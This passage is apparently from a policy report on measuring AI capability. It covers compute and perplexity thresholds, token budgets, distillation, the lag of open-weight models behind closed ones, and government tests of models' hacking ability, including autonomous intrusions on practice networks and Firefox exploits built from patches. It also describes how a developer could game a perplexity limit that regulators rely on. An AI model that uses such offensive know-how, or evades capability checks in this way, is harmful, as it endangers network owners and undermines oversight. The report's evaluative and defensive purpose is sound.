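The figures of four and 20 come from using Llama 2 or Llama 3.1 alone to estimate k. The figure of nine comes from following the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models. The full uncertainty range is wider, from no gain to 50 times a year. A single rate may also be misleading. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some methods help large training runs more than small ones. If many methods do this, a developer with a small budget gains less each year than the average, and the threshold falls more slowly for small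 models.

Anthropic's own figures show that the problem already exists. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had usually been too high. Anthropic's figure includes training after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, an online discussion of the disclosure. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same discussion that "most" leaves open whether the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

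According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers. At the sixfold annual rate, that tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress, so a regulator would need to cut the threshold again, to 10^24, by about September 2027 to keep covering models of the same ability. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thought Anthropic trained its models more efficiently.

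High training compute is still good evidence that a model from a competent developer is capable, but low compute is weak evidence that a model is harmless, and that evidence gets weaker each year.

### Why pretraining loss is not enough either

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's past models in November 2026 and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Unlike a count of training operations, loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods. But it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

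Kaplan's data show how much that stage can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 also had similar losses, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Testers used different settings for some of these models, so small differences mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large. Du and colleagues' finding that equal loss means equal performance evidently does not hold after heavy reinforcement learning.

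Loss can also improve faster than capability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the non-profit evaluator METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of its own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Radar Digital notes that measured capability did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

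A developer could also deliberately make its model's loss look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They still favour limits on perplexity, with auditors to look for such tricks. They also think later training might make today's base models much more capable.

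Later training matters especially for open weights, because anyone who downloads a strong base model can carry it out.

### Computation at the time of use

A model can also do more after training if its user lets it work longer. It can write out more reasoning, try an attack, read the error message and try again. Each attempt uses tokens, so testers call the limit they set a token budget.

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, measured AI models' hacking ability using METR's time horizon method. Researchers first establish how long each task takes a human expert, then test each model on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A three-hour horizon means the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take an expert three hours, however long the model takes.

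The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus that used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The study tracked the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. This length had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-2 could complete tasks that take experts about 30 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, given two million tokens per task, could complete tasks that take about three hours.

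When Lyptus raised the token budget from two million to ten million, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate, with no change to the weights. The comparison covers one model, so it does not show that every model would gain as much. Older models may well gain less, since the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets.

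AISI uses its own tasks to measure a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the trend predicted. AISI could not measure their horizons precisely because they solved almost all of its longest tasks, and it had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

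The general direction is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, July 2025), a forerunner of the Lyptus study, reported a doubling time of about five months but a horizon of only six minutes for the best models. Going from six minutes to three hours at Lyptus's rate would take more than two years, yet the two studies are less than a year apart. Much of the difference must come from how the researchers ran the tests. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters acknowledged that the earlier study had given models only one attempt at each task.

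Larger token budgets need not be expensive. In other tests with up to 50 million tokens, AISI spent about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), by the security researcher Sean Heelan, describes agents that built more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. Heelan argues that the number of tokens a group can process, rather than the number of hackers it employs, may soon limit its ability to attack.

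A threshold on training compute does not account for any of this. For an open-weight model, the only limit on the token budget is the hardware the user owns or rents.

### Distillation and the allegations about Kimi K3

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. The student can learn skills that would have taken far more compute to develop on its own. Companies often distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model without permission usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

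A distilled model's training compute does not include the compute used to train the teacher model it learned from, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of efficiency. An open-weight model could be well below a compute threshold and still owe much of its ability to a closed model above that threshold.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He said that Moonshot ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for this purpose and switched between methods of access to avoid detection (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He also accused the company of using Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies.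 Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers were sceptical, citing the lack of evidence for distillation, and that some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations.

Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but much worse at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation would explain this gap, because Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so few examples would end up in the training data. This is only weak, indirect evidence for the distillation allegation. Moonshot might instead have trained the model little on exploits, and GLM-5.3 shows how much deliberate training can change those scores.

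If The Decoder's explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also limit which dangerous skills a competitor can copy. But they would not stop a competitor from copying general programming ability and then training its own model on exploits.

### Claude Mythos Preview, a jump ahead of the trend

Even a well-measured trend can fail to predict the next model's capabilities. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some sceptics thought the company had exaggerated the model's hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

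Part of the confusion came from testers using two versions of Mythos Preview. An early version was close to GPT-5.5, while the April version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Some older benchmarks also didn't show the difference, because both models already scored near the maximum.

Epoch's result is mainly about exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence that Mythos Preview was also far better at finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

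The case is good evidence that a dangerous skill can appear months before a simple extrapolation predicts. Epoch's comparison does not separate the effects of compute, practice on security tasks, and training methods, so the case is poor evidence about the role of scale. The difference between the two versions shows that a model's abilities can change considerably before release, so a test of an early version may understate the danger of the final one.

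### How soon frontier performance reaches home computers

Better training methods and distillation also let developers fit more capability into a small model. In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A 30-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card.

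If that estimate held for Mythos Preview, a model that runs on a home computer would match it by about April 2027. That date is uncertain because Somala and Emberson measured general performance. A small model that matches a larger one on general tests may still be worse at long attacks or at specialised skills such as exploit development.

Home hardware is also slow. At 50 tokens a second, a computer would take more than two days to generate ten million tokens, the larger budget in the Lyptus study. An attacker who could wait that long would need only the graphics card and electricity, but one in a hurry would rent faster machines.

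## Benchmark comparisons of open-weight and closed models

Open-weight models small enough to run on a home computer may trail the frontier by up to a year, but the largest ones trail it by much less. Researchers measure this gap as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two to ten months, and estimates for a single DeepSeek model differ by a factor of four.

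### How to calculate a lag

The calculation needs a single scale of capability. CAISI builds one by treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))**

CAISI estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI then converts capability into points, so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. In May 2026 it scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

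Once models have scores, the lag is a subtraction of dates, as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, sets out:

**lag = D − T**

An open-weight model's lag at release is the time between the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high and the date its weights were published. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag counted to that date had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed.

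A gap in points is a different measure from a lag in days. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323, 45 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Ergo's gap in points was about one and a half times Kimi's, but its lag of 177 days was nearly twice as long.

The gap in points and the lag in months diverge because the scores of the best closed models do not rise at a steady rate. An eight-point gap is a four-month lag if those scores rise two points a month, but only a two-month lag if they rise four points a month, even though the open-weight model is just as far behind in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier open models had, but added that "the months are denser now".

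A short lag can also hide the fact that better closed models already exist. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ranked above Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out twelve days later, the model it had matched, Fable 5.1, was no longer the best.

### Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 and 2026

The most cited estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed and best open-weight scores at each date and measured how much later open-weight models reached each level of capability that both had reached. The lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, though Epoch reported it as three months in its headline. The difference in scores on the same date averaged 7 ECI points, with an interval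 from 0 to 14.

Those averages include lags of very different lengths. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. In 2024 the gap closed completely when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rated on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini.

In May 2026 Epoch AI used a different method to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, Epoch repeatedly drew a random sample of the benchmark scores and recalculated the index. If the open-weight model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch did not count the closed model as significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval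 from 7 to 11.

The 5% rule is generous to open-weight models, because one that scores lower in nine comparisons out of ten still counts as having caught up. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months. Some tolerance is reasonable, since individual scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, but its interval ran from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days later.

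The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling behind. The October interval already included four months, and the first estimate averaged over levels of capability while the second averaged over days.

### Longer lags on private tests

A separate comparison across 17 benchmarks suggests that both of Epoch's figures are too low. Nine of the benchmarks were public and eight were private, with questions that the organisers kept secret. The analysts measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open-weight model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such measurements, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks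 and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

Contamination could explain the difference. Test questions or their answers sometimes end up in a model's training data, so the model partly remembers what it should be working out. Developers may also tune a model to well-known tests by training it on similar tasks. Both can happen with closed models too, so either would explain the difference only if it affected open-weight models more, which Epoch AI thinks is plausible.

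CAISI's results for two open-weight models fit this pattern. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI, whose suite includes private tests, found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to the suite in advance, so it could not have picked the tests that made DeepSeek look worse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, while yaroslavvb's comparison on the Artificial Analysis index gave a gap of 3.4 months.

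| Open-weight model | Source of the comparison | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own results | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yaroslavvb | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

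The scores on individual tests are harder to interpret. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software bugs to fix, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap could be wider on PortBench because GLM-5.2's training data included the public test's problems, which would inflate its score there, or because GLM-5.2 is worse at rewriting programs. The near-equal scores on public maths contests are even less informative, because the leading models all score about 95% or higher, which leaves little room for a gap.

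Whether a test's questions are secret may also matter less than whether developers tuned their models to it. CTF-Archive is a public set of hacking exercises, yet GLM-5.2 solved only 39% of them, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. Z.ai had not reported results on any hacking benchmark for GLM-5.2. If leaked questions were the whole explanation, GLM-5.2 should have done better on a public test. Tuning to popular tests fits the result better, though GLM-5.2 may be worse at hacking than at ordinary programming.

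The estimate of eight to ten months from private benchmarks may be somewhat too high. OpenAI had access to part of one of these benchmarks, FrontierMath, and closed developers may have seen questions from another, ARC-AGI, when testers ran their models on it. To keep their questions secret, organisers also tend to run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. A badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Private tests are still the better guide to misuse, because an attacker's target is unlikely to resemble a popular public benchmark.

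### Estimates from autumn 2026

Raschka's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro are the most recent general estimates for the best open-weight model. He estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 64 days at release, less than four other flagship models: Llama 3.1 405B (71 days), Kimi K3 (95), DeepSeek-R1 (130) and Ergo (175).

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla promotes open-source software, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's broader estimate. Also in September, Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a narrower skill, visual reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

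Kimi K3.1 Pro also lags closed models by longer when the tasks are harder and less familiar. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that on simulated cyberattacks, Kimi performed comparably to a closed model from June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out.

### Errors in both directions

These estimates all leave out closed models that only the developer or a few partners can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch also omits any model without enough public results. Open-weight models therefore probably lag the best existing model by more than the published figures, though only the developers know how much more.

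Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes the lag look too long, because the tester gets less out of an open-weight model than a determined user would. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on maths tests were 5–10% lower without a special prompt recommended by Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says its tests probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because AISI did not try to optimise their performance. A high effort setting can instead favour the open-weight model. According to thezvi, Kimi K3's published scores all came from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol uses in similar tests.

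Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which makes it more likely that a closed model passes a threshold early by luck and that the measured lag is too long. Missing results for open-weight models also lengthen the measured lag. In October 2025 Epoch had too few scores to rate gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2, and warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was.

Comparisons across several years are also difficult because tests hard enough for the models of 2026 barely distinguish those of 2023. The index that yaroslavvb used ranked a small model, Solar Mini, above stronger models of its day, so yaroslavvb had to exclude it by hand. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares models era by era. It argues that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite its fame, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many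 of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

The most important choice for anyone planning ahead is whether to measure the lag backward or forward. The backward-looking lag is the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model matches, while the forward-looking lag is the time until an open-weight model matches today's best closed model. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 were the forward-looking lag in September 2024 and the backward-looking lag in January 2025.

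The backward-looking lag can be calculated immediately, but the forward-looking lag is unknown until an open-weight model catches up. On 3 December 2026 it was possible to calculate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, but not to know when an open-weight model would score 368. Averaging only the forward-looking lags that have already ended tends to underestimate the lag, because it leaves out the closed models that open ones are taking longest to match. For this reason, AISI warned in July that its measured lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

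### Whether the lag will shrink or grow

Shayne Longpre, who researches AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap was shrinking drastically. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month Chinese lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. At its launch in July, Kimi K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis ranking. That ranking does not measure the lag in time, but Raschka put the model's lag at just over three months, counted from the day its weights came out.

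Mozilla's figures also suggest that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long, but the length of task that open-weight models could complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

Such extrapolations are unreliable. Doubleword's *Prediction* used a trend line to forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Doubleword's own data gave reason to doubt the forecast. Open-weight models had cut their lag on coding from 15 months to one or two, but their lag had grown moderately on most other tests, and the average across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months.

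The newsletter Interconnects expects open-weight models to stay close in coding, where developers can train on public code and automatically check whether an answer works. Elsewhere it expects closed models to keep mastering new and more valuable tasks, with open ones in "perpetual catch-up". The comparison across 17 benchmarks supports this view, since it found that the lag had grown since R1 on both public and private tests. The evidence suggests that the lag changes with each release and differs by skill, rather than shrinking steadily towards zero. Distillation and the willingness of Chinese companies to keep publishing weights could change that quickly.

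### The preparation period

Defenders can use the lag as advance warning. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, and open-weight models usually catch up in about five months, defenders have about five months to prepare before the same ability is available without safeguards. AISI makes this argument about cyberattacks, and describes the lag as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can act.

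The argument assumes that the ability will spread, that defenders have access to the closed model, and that they can finish the work in time. Basing a deadline on the average lag is also risky. If the lag for a given skill is equally likely to be two, five or eight months, the average is five months, but a defender who needs four months to repair a system will be too late a third of the time. Months are the right unit for this kind of planning, though benchmark points are better for judging how far a defender with the best closed model would outmatch an attacker with the best open-weight one.

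A lag also affects how much risk a particular release adds. On the index that yaroslavvb used, only 23 of 324 open-weight models scored higher than every open-weight model before them. Ergo did not in December, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and scored at least as high. The other 301 releases added little to what people could already download, unless they were unusually good at some dangerous skill or cheaper to run.

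The size of the lag between open-weight and closed models doesn't indicate whether a capability is dangerous. Epoch reports a seven-month lag in understanding furniture assembly, for example, which nobody needs to prepare for. A lag also doesn't show that anyone will misuse an open-weight model once it catches up. Even a lag of zero would be harmless if the best closed models could do nothing dangerous. If they could, a two-year lag would only postpone the harm unless people used the time to prepare.

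## Government and independent tests of cyberattack capability

Testers can measure hacking ability more directly than most other dangerous skills, because they can let a model attack a practice target without harming anyone. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have published detailed tests of open-weight models, as have research groups such as Epoch AI. In 2026, most of their estimates put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Some of these open-weight models could still break into a poorly defended practice network without help, and their safeguards rarely interfered.

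### Short tasks and practice networks

A short skill task gives the model one bounded problem, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text to show that it succeeded. AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 tasks it uses to compare older and newer models, 18 require technical skill but little background in security, 25 require one to three years in security, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten.

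Testers can run many short tasks cheaply, so the scores are fairly precise. But the tester does part of the attacker's work by choosing a target with a flaw that the model can exploit in one short session. The tasks don't test whether the model can pick which of a company's machines to attack, or use something it found on one machine to attack another hours later.

Testers use practice networks, called cyber ranges, to test models on these longer attacks. For open-weight models, they have most often used AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its score is the number of steps it completes.

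The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company. It has no security staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Its builders also planted a route they knew would work. But the test is harder than a real attack in one way, because the model has to do everything alone, while in a real attack a criminal with some skill could help it past a step where it was stuck.

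### Results on short tasks

For its July 2026 study, AISI gave models five attempts at each of the 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6.

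But by July, Opus 4.6 was no longer the best closed model. The gap to the newest closed models was widest on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to making the target run any program the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution).

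The table shows the share of milestones that models reached in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The average for the leading American models comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Assessment | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2: 21% | Claude Opus 4.8: 38%; GPT-5.5: 41%; Claude Mythos Preview: 57% |
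| UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | GLM-5.2: 24%; Kimi K3: 32% | Leading American models: 76% on average |

The governments did not name the models behind the 76% average, so that figure is hard to compare with the scores in the row above. GLM-5.2's score differed by about three points between the two assessments, which is a reason to ignore small differences. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than that, and it trails the American models by much more.

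The scores also understate the difference in outcomes because they count partial progress. Kimi K3 reached about a third of the milestones but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. Bad luck is an implausible explanation, since even a model with a 7% chance of success on each flaw would fail on all 41 only about 5% of the time.

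*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is an independent evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills. Irregular ran the model on its own machines in three sets of tests: bounded technical tasks, multi-stage attacks, and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. GLM-5.2 did best on the bounded tasks, solving three that required several steps of exploitation and a change of plan when the first approach failed.

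### Results on whole networks

On The Last Ones, AISI gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 needed slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7, and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability. AISI summarised its results as a lag of four to seven months, which is fair for GLM-5.2 but understates V4 Pro's lag on this test.

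AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has only a few networks. It also cannot tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the technical skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. An attacker could make up for poor planning more easily than for missing skill, by giving the model better software for keeping notes or by taking over the planning.

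Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that, given access and instructions, it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones three months earlier. By July, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

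Ten attempts are too few to measure success rates precisely. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 completed the network twice in ten attempts, and the difference between one success and two could easily be chance. The average number of steps is a better way to compare models.

The single success still matters, because an attacker can try again. If Kimi K3 had a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, it would succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. On a real network, some of the failures would probably alert the owner, which The Last Ones does not take into account.

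AISI has since built harder networks with some of the defences that The Last Ones lacks. One, Doing Life, represents a small company that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs real-time antivirus software, and the weaker login methods are turned off (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, did so in two (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*). The two models also performed comparably on the other two new networks.

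This result is more worrying than Kimi K3's single success in July because basic security measures did not reliably stop the attack. It is also surprising because Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot had removed hacking data before publishing the weights. Either the removal had little effect on this kind of attack, or the model would have done even better without it. AISI tested Kimi through an online interface rather than from downloaded files, so it may not have tested exactly the version that people can download.

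### How far behind open-weight models are in hacking

The estimates of the lag depend on the test and the model, as the table shows.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
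| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, combined hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

In October 2026, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported an estimate based on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, scored about as high as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

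That figure may be closer to AISI's than it looks. Mantell and Stewart counted back from October in their summary of the result, but Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. Counting from that date would make the lag about five months. The estimate also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

Z.ai's own figures make GLM-5.3 look better than Epoch's index does. The company reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. Axios noted that this was higher than the scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 scored below both models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into an attack. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, so CyberGym is likely to show it at its best.

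It is less clear whether the lag in hacking is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The later estimate of four to seven months is shorter, but it comes from only two open-weight models, and the earlier one comes from internal tests. In December AISI reported that the gap had "broadly held" since July, while open-weight models had become better at hacking. For a company with a poorly defended network, that improvement matters more than the size of the gap.

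### From published fixes to working Firefox exploits

The strongest evidence that an open-weight model can attack real software comes from a study of Firefox. The browser's source code is public, so anyone can read a security fix during the patch gap, the time between the fix's publication and the updated browser reaching users. A fix gives attackers a strong hint about the flaw it repairs, but turning the hint into an attack used to require skills few people have.

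In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce such exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. The file-stealing web page that Epoch's staff built with GLM-5.3 was an exploit of this kind.

Almost any criminal group can afford a thousand dollars, and Firefox is a mature product whose developers take security seriously, so the study is more informative than a success on a practice network with a planted attack route. But the model exploited flaws that Firefox's developers had already found and fixed. Each exploit would work only against users who had not installed the update, and browser makers can reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

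Closed models can also turn patches into exploits. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built eight exploits that could run code on the victim's computer. It built another eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and these gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build exploits with their safeguards turned off, but fewer. These figures can't be used to measure how far GLM-5.3 lags behind closed models, because the two teams used different patches and counted different things.

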